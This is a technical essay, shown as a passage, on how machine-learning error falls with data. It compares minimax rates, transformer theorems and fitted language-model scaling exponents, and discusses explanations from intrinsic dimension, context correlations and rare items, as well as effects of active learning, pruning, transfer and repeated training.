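| Average of ridge functions | about 1/2 | about 4 times |
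| Sum of one-variable functions | 2/3 | 2.8 times |

So an argument from minimax bounds to slow progress depends almost entirely on which of these rows, if any, describes the task.

### Why kernel methods can't use all of this structure

Several classical methods, including window averages and kernel ridge regression, predict with a weighted sum of the recorded labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Statisticians call these linear methods. A linear method therefore can't use the labels to adjust how finely it fits each region.

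A function of one input with a sudden step at an unknown place shows how much accuracy this loses. A window of width h blurs the step over a distance of about h, which adds about h to the average squared error. Noise adds about 1/(nh). The sum is smallest when h is about n^(-1/2), so the excess risk falls as n^(-1/2). A method that adapts to the labels can use narrow windows near the step and wide ones elsewhere.

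Suzuki studies functions whose rises and falls add up to at most a fixed amount. For this class, no linear method can guarantee a rate better than n^(-1/2), but the best-fitting deep network achieves n^(-2/3) up to logarithmic factors.

With more inputs the difference can be much greater. Schmidt-Hieber considers functions of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), where h is an unknown function of one variable with smoothness of at most 1. He compares networks with a wavelet method, which adds up small localised waves. Even with the best choice of waves, the wavelet method can't beat the exponent for unstructured functions of d variables. With ten inputs and smoothness 1, that exponent is 1/6, compared with 2/3 for a network. The waves line up with the ten axes, but the function varies along a diagonal, so describing it takes a great many of them. A network can compute the sum in its first layer, and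 then it only has to learn a function of one variable.

Depth helps with composed functions because a large network can be built from smaller ones. *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network* (2019) builds a small subnetwork for each part and stacks them in the order of the composition, which takes relatively few weights. Ignoring constants, Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires about 14,000 nonzero weights for the tournament with 100 variables and a million examples, and about ten million for an unstructured function with a limited slope. The rate improves because fewer weights mean less error from noise.

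### Minimax theorems for transformers

Large language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence of tokens. Three papers from 2026 study the statistical rates of transformers.

*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^(s,λ) Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) gives the most general result, assuming only that the function to be learned is smooth. It proves that the best-fitting transformer achieves Stone's rate up to logarithmic factors. This matches the classical lower bound, so transformers are as good as any method on this class. But the result is also the least encouraging about data, because the dimension in the rate is the size of the whole input. For 1,000 tokens with 100 numbers each, the dimension is 100,000. With smoothness 1, r is then 1/50,001, and halving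 the excess risk requires multiplying the amount of data by a number with over 15,000 digits. The class is therefore far too large to explain why transformers learn language.

Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, assume much more. The input is a mixture of several documents plus a query that points to one of them, and the task is to predict a number that depends only on that document, such as how positive its tone is. They treat each document as a probability distribution over tokens, assume that these distributions are very smooth, and require the documents to be clearly distinguishable. The excess risk of the best-fitting transformer is then

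exp(−c·(log n)^(α/(α+1))),

where c is a constant and α measures the smoothness.

This falls more slowly than any power of n, but much faster than 1/log n. In one of their examples α is 2. If c were also 1, the error would be about 0.003 at a million examples and 0.0001 at a trillion, and the local decay exponent would fall from 0.28 to 0.22 over that range. Kawata and Suzuki also prove a lower bound of the same form, in a slightly different setting. But c may differ between the two bounds, so they may be far apart. If one c is twice the other, the smaller error is the square of the larger.

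*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) begins by explaining why next-token prediction requires some structure. If the next token depends on the previous two in a way that differs from document to document, then without further assumptions a learner can only count what followed each pair earlier in the same document. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has 900 million possible pairs, so the document would have to be billions of tokens long.

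Kong and colleagues therefore assume that tokens correspond to points in a low-dimensional space, where words with similar meanings are close together. Two smooth functions determine the tokens' probabilities. One is shared by all documents and represents general features of language, while the other represents the context of the particular document. For this model they prove an upper bound on a transformer's excess log loss that depends on the size of the vocabulary and on the number and length of the documents. An upper bound alone doesn't show how much better another method could do. The model, which Kong and colleagues regard as a starting point, also limits how much the probabilities of different tokens can vary, whereas in real text most tokens have a negligible chance of coming next.

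### What training can find in practice

Most of these theorems concern the network that fits the training data best among all networks in some class, but no one knows how to find that network in general. Suzuki therefore calls the bound for deep networks "ideal". In practice, engineers start from random weights and use gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little to reduce the training error.

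Schmidt-Hieber's theorem shows how much imperfect training limits a network's accuracy. Let Δ be the gap between the network's training error and the lowest training error possible in its class. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess risk is the larger of Δ and the statistical rate. If Δ stays at 0.01, more data can't reduce the excess risk much below 0.01.

A low training error isn't enough either. The theorem requires a network with few nonzero weights, and a network with more weights than examples can also fit the noise. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network regression* cites a proof that some networks with the lowest possible training error do poorly on new data.

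The same paper proves a rate for a network that gradient descent has actually trained. The network consists of many small networks in parallel, with suitable starting weights and step sizes. Its excess risk falls almost as n^(-2s/(2s+d)), which is optimal for smooth functions without further structure. But d is the full number of inputs. The rate stays the same if gradient descent trains only the last layer and leaves the other weights at their random starting values. So the proof doesn't rely on the network learning useful features, which the faster rates require.

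*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) analyzes transformers with the training process included. The excess risk first falls exponentially with computation C, then as C^(-1/7). However, Yang assumes that training behaves like a kernel method, with weights that stay close to their starting values, and describes the result as a baseline that a theory of feature learning should improve on.

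The data may determine far more than a practical method can find. Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of 20 of them, except that one label in ten has the wrong sign. The learner has to find which 20 numbers matter, and there are about 3 × 10^41 possible sets.

On 1,000 examples, the right set predicts about 900 labels correctly and a wrong set about 500. The probability that any wrong set predicts at least 750 correctly is less than 10^(-15). So 1,000 examples almost certainly determine which set is right, but checking every set would take more steps than any computer could carry out.

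Gradient descent works with averages over examples, such as the average of the label times some function of the input. The products of different sets are uncorrelated, so no function of the input can be noticeably correlated with more than a few of these products. For a typical set, the squared correlation is at most about 1 in 3 × 10^41. A learner that relies on such averages therefore needs roughly 10^41 fresh examples to distinguish the right set from the others. Yet a product of 20 numbers is a tree of two-variable multiplications, the kind of function that can be learned quickly according to the theorems on composition.

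Other algorithms can do better. If all the labels are correct, solving linear equations finds the set from slightly more than 1,000 examples. With a tenth of the labels wrong, about a hundred of the equations are false, and the method fails. The argument about averages also doesn't strictly apply to gradient descent that uses the same examples many times, but that is little reason to expect it to find the set.

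Many real tasks are probably easier, because a learner can detect their parts one at a time. Suppose the label is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and so on, up to the product of all 20 numbers. This label is clearly correlated with x₁, so a learner can identify x₁ first. It then has only 999 candidates for x₂ and 998 for x₃. Two thousand examples are enough for each step.

When limited computation keeps the error above the statistical floor, as in the example with the product of 20 numbers, more computation can replace data. A slow learning curve in practice is therefore weak evidence that the error is near the floor.

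## Whether measured exponents match the theory

Text is much easier to learn than the hardest functions in the largest classes. For an input of 1,000 tokens, Lai and Sun's theorem gives r = 1/50,001 if the only assumption is that the function's slope is limited, but the data exponents researchers have fitted to language models range from roughly 0.04 to 0.4. Several theories attribute these exponents to some structure in text. Deciding between them is hard because quite different structures lead to the same formula and the exponents are uncertain.

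### Fitted exponents since 2020

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reports a data exponent *a* of 0.095 for transformers trained on subsets of a collection of web pages. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) reports 0.28, based on more than 400 trained models. *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reports 0.366, from fitting the same formula again to Hoffmann's measurements, as read off a published graph.

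Newer fits by Ludziejewski and colleagues (2025) cover mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) lists the fitted exponents, which rise from 0.197 for one expert to 0.265 for 32.

If a equalled the theoretical exponent 2s/(2s+d), then d/s would be 2(1 − a)/a.

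| Fit | Measured exponent a | Implied d/s | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.095 | 19 | 1,500 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.28 | 5.1 | 12 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.366 | 3.5 | 6.6 times |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2025, one expert | 0.197 | 8.2 | 34 times |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2025, 32 experts | 0.265 | 5.5 | 14 times |

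The exponent depends on smoothness s and dimension d only through the ratio d/s, so a fit can determine only that ratio. An exponent of 0.095 is equally compatible with 19 dimensions and smoothness 1, or with 190 dimensions and smoothness 10. Testing the formula requires measuring s or d in another way.

Miñoza, Legara and Monterola (2026), in *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning*, report dimensions from 5.3 for mathematics to 26.3 for language, but they calculate these figures by dividing 2 by published exponents. The figures only restate the exponents, so they can't confirm that dimension is the cause of the exponents' values.

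### How the irreducible loss affects the exponent

Much of the difference between 0.095 and 0.28 may come from the choice of formula. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes, which treats the irreducible loss as zero. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the irreducible loss along with the exponent. For a very large model, their formula is

loss(n) = 1.69 + 410.7·n^(-0.28),

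which gives 2.93 at a billion tokens and 2.34 at ten billion. A straight line through these two points has a slope of about 0.098, almost the same as Kaplan's exponent. The closeness is partly luck, since the texts differed and another range would give another slope. But the effect is general. The slope of the total loss is a multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible, and here that share falls from 42% to 28%.

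The 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues shows how weakly the measurements determine a. It puts the irreducible loss at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Between a billion and a trillion tokens, the original and refitted formulas never differ by more than about 3% in total loss. At a trillion tokens, though, the excess loss is 0.18 under the original formula and 0.085 under the refit. The amount of data needed to halve the excess loss also differs by almost a factor of two.

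Small exponents are also hard to establish over a limited range of data sizes. With a = 0.1 and no irreducible loss, a thousand times more data only halves the loss, and when the loss changes so little, many other curves look much like a power law. Lavie and colleagues' warning that the power law itself may be an artefact is most relevant here.

### Dimension as the explanation

Perhaps the most natural theory is that the inputs lie near a surface of low dimension. From here on, d is this intrinsic dimension. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) use this idea to predict how error falls with the number of parameters N when data is unlimited. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into roughly N cells, each about N^(-1/d) wide. Common networks compute functions made of linear pieces, and if f is smooth, each piece differs from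 it by about the square of the cell's width, or N^(-2/d). The squared error therefore falls as N^(-4/d).

To test this, Sharma and Kaplan used a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs to label data, and trained "student" networks of various sizes to imitate it on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. They then measured d in the last hidden layer of each student and found that it closely matched 4 divided by the fitted exponent.

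The method for measuring d uses distances between neighbouring points. In d dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically 2^(1/d) times as far away as the nearest. This ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100, so the differences soon become hard to detect. Sharma and Kaplan found the method fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions, but above that its estimates were usually too low.

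Another experiment added up the outputs of several teachers that each used different inputs. The measured dimension was roughly the sum of the teachers' dimensions, but the exponent was that of the most complex teacher alone. In Schmidt-Hieber's theorem for composed functions, the hardest part likewise sets the rate. So even a correct measurement of d can make a task look harder than it is.

The results for real data were mixed. Small image classifiers matched the theory well on one standard collection, but the power laws were less clear on three others. For language, the known exponent for the number of parameters was 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 in a 117-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. This doesn't contradict their theory, because they treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent to allow for f having a simpler structure. As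 a prediction of the exponent, though, 4/90 is too low by a factor of 1.7.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to the amount of data and distinguish two regimes. In the resolution-limited regime, the network is large enough to reproduce every training label, and its error on a new input depends on the distance to the nearest training example, which is about n^(-1/d). With exact labels and smooth functions, they expect an exponent of 4/d, and their teacher–student experiments matched this. Again, the relation was less clear for standard image datasets.

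Merging 100 image categories into broader ones had no visible effect on the exponent, but adding random noise to the images affected it strongly. This fits a theory in which the exponent depends mainly on the inputs, because noise makes the images vary in more directions, while merging categories leaves the images unchanged.

In the variance-limited regime, where the network is small and the data are plentiful, the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks as 1/n on every dataset, as in a parametric problem. Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with networks of about 1,000 parameters. The limit is the lowest loss that such a small network can reach, which may be far above the irreducible loss, so an exponent of 1 does not imply a low loss. A fit across the transition between regimes would give an exponent that describes neither regime.

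*Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (Havrilla and Liao, 2024) proves that, when s is at most 1, the excess risk of the best-fitting transformer is at most of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes exact labels, and the bound isn't tight for such labels because the best possible exponent is 2s/d. But next tokens are partly random, so the formula is a reasonable guess for text.

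One study trained networks with 125 million parameters on three collections: web pages (OpenWebText), database code, and TinyStories, a set of short children's stories written by language models. The amount of data varied by a factor of about a thousand. The observed exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions from the measured dimension were within 0.02 of them. The predictions also ranked the collections correctly, with TinyStories the fastest to learn and OpenWebText the slowest.

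An error of 0.02 is fairly large on this scale, though, because it makes an exponent of 0.12 consistent with any dimension from 12 to 18. Havrilla and Liao also assumed smoothness 1 without measuring it, and they fitted straight lines to the total loss, whereas the theorem is about the excess loss.

One prediction can be tested without knowing s or d. In this theory, the exponent for the number of parameters, a_N, is 2s/d, and it follows that

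a = a_N/(1 + a_N).

The measured exponent is higher than this predicts in all three fits: 0.095 against a predicted 0.07 in Kaplan's, 0.28 against 0.25 in Hoffmann's, and 0.366 against 0.26 in the 2024 refit. In the fits for mixtures of experts, Zoubeirou a Mayaki finds that the measured exponent exceeds the prediction by 28% with one expert and by 97% with 32. As the number of experts grows, a_N falls from 0.182 to 0.156, so a should also fall, but it rises.

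### Measuring the dimension of text

The dimension account also needs a reliable value of d, and published estimates for text vary widely. For OpenWebText, Havrilla and Liao found 16 to 19 dimensions in the final layer of their networks, depending on the layer's width. Zoubeirou a Mayaki found 44 to 50 in the middle layers of four GPT-2 models. With smoothness 1, these two estimates imply exponents of about 0.1 and 0.04. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds between 5 and 38 dimensions in a range of open-weight models, in layers 768 to 4,096 numbers wide. Sharma and Kaplan measured over 90 dimensions across separate passages but only about 7 within a single passage of 1,024 tokens.

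Zoubeirou a Mayaki used direct measurements of the dimension d to predict exponents, and compared them with exponents fitted to new learning curves. The dimension was 23 for TinyStories, 32 for WikiText (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and 45 for OpenWebText. With smoothness 1, the predicted exponents are 0.080, 0.059 and 0.043, and the fitted ones were close.

However, this is a weak test. The training sets had between 50,000 and 800,000 tokens, at most the length of a few novels. The paper also chose the smoothness to suit the results. It lists a measured exponent of about 0.043 with smoothness 1 and one of about 0.062 with smoothness 1.5 for the same dataset, OpenWebText. On all three datasets, the curves for the number of parameters fit best with smoothness 0.5 and those for the amount of data with 1 to 1.5, although the theory uses the same smoothness in both formulas.

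Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, doubt that the usual estimators measure dimension. In almost all networks, the change in a layer's output is at most proportional to the change in its input. Such a map can't increase the dimension of a surface, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. But the estimates rise over the early layers, both in image classifiers and in three language models with about seven billion parameters each. The estimates are therefore both too low and wrong about which layers have more dimensions.

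A layer can stretch a direction in which the data barely vary. This leaves the true dimension unchanged but raises the apparent dimension measured from a few thousand examples. A learner with limited data has the same limited resolution, so the apparent dimension may be more relevant than the true one. But it depends on the sample size and the layer, so it can't simply replace the fixed d in the theorems.

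### How far back a model can look

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent without using dimension or smoothness. In its theory, more data helps mainly by letting a model use text from further back.

Tokens that are close together in a text are strongly correlated, and the correlation weakens with distance. Suppose that the strongest correlation between tokens t positions apart falls as t^(-β). With n training tokens, random fluctuations in the counts produce apparent correlations of about n^(-1/2). A real correlation stands out only if t^(-β) is larger than this, so the longest usable distance is about

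t* = n^(1/(2β)).

Now let H(t) be the entropy of the next token given the previous t tokens. This is the lowest loss that any predictor could reach by looking back t tokens. Suppose that H(t) approaches its limit as t^(-γ). A model that makes the best possible use of the last t* tokens, and no use of earlier ones, then has an excess loss of order

(t*)^(-γ) = n^(-γ/(2β)),

so the predicted exponent is a = γ/(2β).

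The argument assumes that the model quickly learns to use everything within its range. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this for predictions made from at most 12 previous tokens, which approached their limits faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires. They expect the assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks.

They measured β by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained networks at each context length. For short contexts, these losses levelled off as the training set grew, and networks with different designs gave consistent results.

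| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (decay of entropy with context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (decay of correlation with distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Growth of t* with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Predicted exponent a | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. For WikiText, the range of slopes compatible with all eight points on the learning curve overlapped the predicted range. For TinyStories, the ranges overlapped for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points.

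The theory also predicts that the learning curves for different context lengths t will coincide if one divides the amount of data by t^(2β) and multiplies the loss by t^γ. The measured curves largely did. This is better evidence than one matching slope, because a wrong β or γ would keep the curves from coinciding. One exception was a network similar to Meta's Llama, whose curves for TinyStories coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7.

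The prediction depends partly on the networks, since γ comes from networks trained on the same text. The rescaling also works only if the limit of H(t) is negligible over the range tested, so the comparison is again with the slope of the total loss. If the limit is substantial, the excess loss falls with a larger exponent than reported.

A bigger concern is that the result may not hold at larger scales. In these experiments, t* reached only a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the correlations decay at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues used the rate for shorter distances. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of more than 100,000. If β or γ is different at those distances, the exponent will be different too.

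With smoothness 1, Zoubeirou a Mayaki's dimensions predict exponents less than half as large as these. With smoothness 2.6, they would predict both almost exactly. It is intriguing that one value works for both texts, but fitting one adjustable number to two datasets is a weak test of the theory.

### Rare items and kernel spectra

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, derives power laws from an even simpler learner, which memorises the label of each item it sees and fails on every new one. Suppose the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(-1-α). After n examples, the learner has seen most items with a frequency above 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+α)). The remaining items have a total frequency of order

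n^(-α/(1+α)),

and this is the error. The error on any one item falls exponentially, as in the fungus example, and the power law arises because there are always rarer items still to learn. An exponent of 0.095 requires α = 0.10, and 0.28 requires α = 0.39. Word frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, so a small α is plausible, though the items need not be words.

Hutter observes that a model with a fixed number of parameters normally gives an exponent of 1/2 or 1, depending on the measure of error. The smaller exponents of real networks therefore suggest that the amount to learn from the data is unlimited. However, Hutter's experiments use artificial data, and the learner can't generalise from one item to a similar one.

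*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the items are separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which a network learns in order of how often they are useful. Cagnetta and colleagues report that later authors proved versions of this for several artificial problems. But Cagnetta and colleagues also cite Barkeshli and colleagues (2026), who found power-law learning curves for random walks on graphs, where the data contain no explicit power law. So a power law in the loss doesn't prove that the underlying items follow one.

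Kernel methods suggest another explanation. They describe each input by a fixed list of features, and the variances of these features across the data make up the kernel's spectrum. If the i-th largest variance falls as i^(-1-α) and the labels are exact, Bahri and colleagues derive a loss that falls as n^(-α). In their experiments using random features on images of handwritten digits, the measured spectrum predicted the exponent well.

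*Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (Bi and Calhoun, 2025) gives the exponent 2s/(2s + 1/β) for kernel regression with noisy labels. Here s measures how well the function being learned aligns with the features that vary most, and the i-th feature has variance of about i^(-β). (The paper prints i^(-1/β), for which the formula doesn't hold.) When training data come from several sources, the source with the slowest decay in variance determines the exponent, so adding an easy type of text would not improve it.

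A spectrum of fixed features probably can't predict a language model's exponent, because the model learns its features during training. Bahri and colleagues found that the loss fell noticeably faster with trained features than with random ones.

In all these theories, the learner works through a long list of things from most to least important, and α describes how quickly importance declines. With noisy labels and features whose variances fall as i^(-1-α), the exponent for a typical function is α/(1+α), as in the earlier calculation for Gaussian processes. Hutter's memorising learner has the same exponent. If α = 2s/d, then α/(1+α) equals 2s/(2s+d). A learning curve alone therefore can't show whether the list consists of rare facts, weak features or small bumps.

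The relation a = a_N/(1 + a_N) doesn't distinguish the two theories either. A network that stores the N most common items has an error of order N^(-α), so the relation holds for rare items too. Its failures therefore count against both theories in their simplest forms. For exact labels, Bahri and colleagues predict a = a_N, which is closer to the measurements in some cases. The two exponents are 0.366 and 0.348 in the 2024 refit, and 0.197 and 0.182 for a single expert. But next tokens are not exact labels, and with 32 experts the exponents are far apart, at 0.265 and 0.156.

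### A fitted slope is not a floor

Even an exponent that matched the theory perfectly would describe only how one method learns from one kind of data. In the fits for mixtures of experts, the type of text is the same throughout, but halving the excess loss takes 34 times as much data with one expert and 14 times as much with 32. The exact figures depend on the fitted formula, in which the exponent changes steadily with the logarithm of the number of experts. Measured exponents for TinyStories also vary with the set-up. They are about 0.08 in Zoubeirou a Mayaki's experiments, between 0.10 and 0.15 in Havrilla and Liao's, and around 0.185 in Cagnetta and colleagues'.

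Network design doesn't always matter this much. Sharma and Kaplan note that transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, had very similar exponents for the number of parameters. This suggests that the text strongly influences the exponent, but two kinds of network are too few to represent every method.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that their formula may reflect a fundamental limit, since a model can hardly use correlations that it can't distinguish from chance. But they add that convolutional networks do better than the formula predicts on artificial data with a hierarchical structure. These networks apply the same operations at every position, so they can combine evidence from many places. Something similar might work for real text. For example, most words are more likely to appear again once a text has used them. This effect may be too weak to detect for a single rare word at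 a distance of 500 tokens, but a learner that assumes all words behave this way can pool the evidence from the whole vocabulary and detect the effect with far less data.

Even if someone measured s and d independently and found that a language model's exponent was exactly 2s/(2s+d), a better method could still exist. In Schmidt-Hieber's comparison of wavelets with neural networks, an observer who saw only the wavelet method's learning curve could find that it matched the formula for ten inputs exactly and conclude that no method could learn faster from the data, although a neural network can learn the same functions much faster.

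## Data that the theorems do not cover

A minimax bound holds for every method, but the theorems behind it assume four things about the data: the n examples are independent, they come from the same distribution as the future cases, the learner doesn't choose them, and they are the learner's only source of information about f apart from the function class. AI developers depart from all four assumptions. Some departures change the decay exponent, some change only the constant, and some change neither.

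Examples are usually less useful when they depend on each other. Suppose the agronomist's records come in groups of ten adjoining fields with the same measurements and the same weather damage. A thousand records are then no more informative than a hundred independent ones. An excess risk that follows c·n^(-r) becomes 10^r times as large, but r stays the same. The exponent shrinks only if correlations fade very slowly. For example, if the correlation between the noise in two records falls as t^(-1/2), where t is their distance in the list, the squared error of a simple average falls as n^(-1/2) instead of 1/n.

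A change of distribution also tends to affect only the constant. If no kind of field is more than B times as common in the future as in the records, the excess risk on future fields is at most B times the excess risk on fields like those in the records. But if 2% of future fields have a soil type that never occurs in the records, more records of the old kind might not reduce the error on those fields.

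### Examples that the learner chooses

A learner that chooses its own examples can sometimes do far better than one given random examples. With n random examples, the estimate of a threshold between 0 and 1 is off by about 1/(2n). If the learner instead asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, every question halves that interval. After 20 questions, its estimate is as accurate as one from about two million random examples.

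Statisticians call this active learning. If we assume only that f is smooth, it can't improve the exponent. Castro, Willett and Nowak prove in *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* that the floor is still of order n^(-2s/(2s+d)) when the learner picks each input after seeing all earlier results. The records still have to cover every cell of the bump construction, because knowing the sign of one bump doesn't help the learner choose the next input.

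Choosing which records to collect does help when the difficulty lies in a small part of the input space. Castro and colleagues consider piecewise-constant functions, which have a fixed value in each of several regions and jump at the boundaries. If we divide the cube into cells of side h, the boundaries pass through about h^(-(d-1)) of them. A learner that gets those cells wrong has an error of about their total volume, which is h. With random records, the learner has to cover all h^(-d) cells, so h and the error are both about n^(-1/d). A learner that knows roughly where the boundaries are can put all its records there and cover only h^(-(d-1)) cells, which gives an error of about n^(-1/(d-1)).

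No active method can guarantee a better exponent than 1/(d−1). To approach it, Castro and colleagues use half the records to estimate roughly where the boundaries are, then collect the other half near those estimated locations. With two inputs and boundaries without cusps, this raises the exponent from 1/2 to 2/3, and further rounds can bring it arbitrarily close to 1. The first round must not miss any part of a boundary, because later rounds collect no records there.

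The gain is equivalent to having one fewer input. With two inputs, halving the error takes twice the data instead of four times. With ten inputs, it still takes 512 times the data instead of 1,024 times.

*Optimal Sampling Density for Nonparametric Regression* (2021) mentions Bull's more optimistic result that active learning can beat the usual exponent on suitable subsets of a smoothness class, and that the functions for which it can't are in some sense negligible. Whether they are negligible depends on how one counts functions. For functions drawn from a Gaussian process, the uncertainty left after n measurements depends only on where the learner measured, so seeing the results doesn't help the learner choose the next input. In the paper's own experiment, the faster rate also did not appear at moderate sample sizes, which are the ones that matter for active learning.

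### Examples that a filter selects

Developers can also discard part of the data they already have, which in 2022 looked like a possible way around power laws. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a classifier that separates two classes with a plane in many dimensions, and kept only the training examples closest to the plane. When they kept a fixed fraction, the error at first fell exponentially with the number of examples kept, n, but then slowed to the usual 1/n rate. When they discarded a larger share as the dataset grew, the error kept falling exponentially.

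The minimax bounds still apply to a rule that discards examples and trains on the rest, because the rule is itself a method that learns from the whole collection. The lower bound on its error therefore depends on the original number of examples. For a threshold, only two of the n examples are worth keeping, but the error is still about 1/(2n). Similarly, if the error falls exponentially with the number of examples kept, the original collection has to grow exponentially with that number.

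Pruning can save computation, and it can also save labels if the rule can rank unlabelled examples. Sorscher and colleagues found that image classifiers improved faster than a power law in the size of the pruned dataset. But when they compared ten ranking rules on ImageNet, a large standard collection of images, most did poorly. The best existing rules needed a lot of computation and a label for every image, so they developed one that needs less computation and no labels, and works about as well. A year later, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) reported that rules which score each example separately generally fail when they keep less than about 30% of the data, which is the range where pruning would have to work to beat a power law.

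Tests on language models suggest that the best data filter depends on the computing budget. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares training on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web collection. The strictest filter gives the highest accuracy at small budgets, but lighter filters overtake it as budgets grow. The shift is much more gradual if the model's size stays fixed.

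*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) goes further and finds that, with enough computation, models learn best from an unfiltered Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Large models with enough training even benefited from text that most developers would consider poor. The experiments used scaled-down versions of the archive, so they don't show how much computation the full archive would require. Better public corpora measurably improve models trained with ordinary amounts of computation, but filtering mainly helps when there is too little computation to use all the data.

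### What pretraining leaves to learn

Records of other problems can supply much of the information that a new problem requires. Suppose all varieties of wheat respond to growing conditions in the same way, except that some are more productive overall. The expected yield of variety i is β_i·ψ(x), where β_i is a single number and ψ is an unknown function shared by all varieties. If x consists of ten measurements and the slope of ψ is limited, the exponent for learning ψ is 1/6, so reaching an excess risk of 0.01 takes about a trillion records, ignoring constants. But those records can come from any mixture of varieties. Once the agronomist knows ψ, only β_i is unknown for a new variety. With a noise variance of 1, the excess risk after n records of that variety is 1/n, so a hundred records are enough to reach 0.01.

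Transfer therefore raises the exponent for the new variety from 1/6 to 1. The agronomist still has to learn ψ, but only once.

Language models do something similar when they pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, analyse a simplified transformer in which a deep network computes N features of each input and one attention layer combines them. It pretrains on T regression tasks with n examples each, and then receives n examples of a new task. If the tasks are random functions with smoothness s, the error of the best-fitting transformer on the new task is at most of order

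N^(-2s/d) + N·log(N)/n + N²·log(N)/T.

The first term is the error that remains because N features can't represent the function exactly. The second comes from the limited number of examples in the prompt, and the third from the limited number of pretraining tasks. When T is at least of order n^((2s+2d)/(2s+d)), the best choice of N gives Stone's rate n^(-2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithm. For s = d and prompts of 1,000 examples, this condition requires about 10,000 tasks, ignoring constants.

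This is no better than what a good method could do on the new task alone, because tasks that range over the whole class have little in common except their smoothness. Pretraining helps when the tasks share unknown features. Without it, a learner would have to allow for a larger class of rougher functions, and the exponent for that class is lower. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki show that a transformer can learn the shared features from enough tasks and then beat the rate for the larger class. They also prove lower bounds that depend on both n and T. When the features are unknown, no method reaches the optimal rate with too few pretraining tasks. This agrees with experiments in which in-context learning emerged only when the pretraining tasks were diverse enough.

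The exponent on the new task can also improve gradually as pretraining data grow. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization*, study a method that looks for features that make even the hardest pretraining task simple. With m examples per pretraining task, the excess risk on a new task falls roughly as n^(-(β − δ)), where β is the best exponent that any available features allow. The shortfall δ is at most of order 1/(log m)^γ, with γ between 0 and 1.

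Even if γ is 1, halving this bound on the shortfall requires squaring m, for example increasing it from a million examples per task to a trillion. The result is also rather abstract so far. Fukuchi and colleagues say that constructing a concrete set of features that satisfies one of their assumptions is an open problem.

### More computation on the same text

Developers may soon have to get more out of a limited stock of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold each year. One response is to train on the same text several times. This does not change the minimax bound, which already allows unlimited computation, but it can bring a learner closer to the bound.

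*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which training on the same text for up to four passes was almost as good as training on fresh text, but the gains diminished rapidly after that. With too many passes, a network begins to memorise its training text, and its loss on new text rises.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues found ways to postpone this. They trained on only 200 million tokens but set no limit on computation. The best ordinary training gave a loss of 3.75. They then raised weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at every step, to as much as 30 times its usual value. Loss then kept falling as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43. Using an ensemble, which averages the outputs of many separately trained models, lowered the estimated limit to 3.17. Ordinary training would need about 5.17 times as much text to match that.

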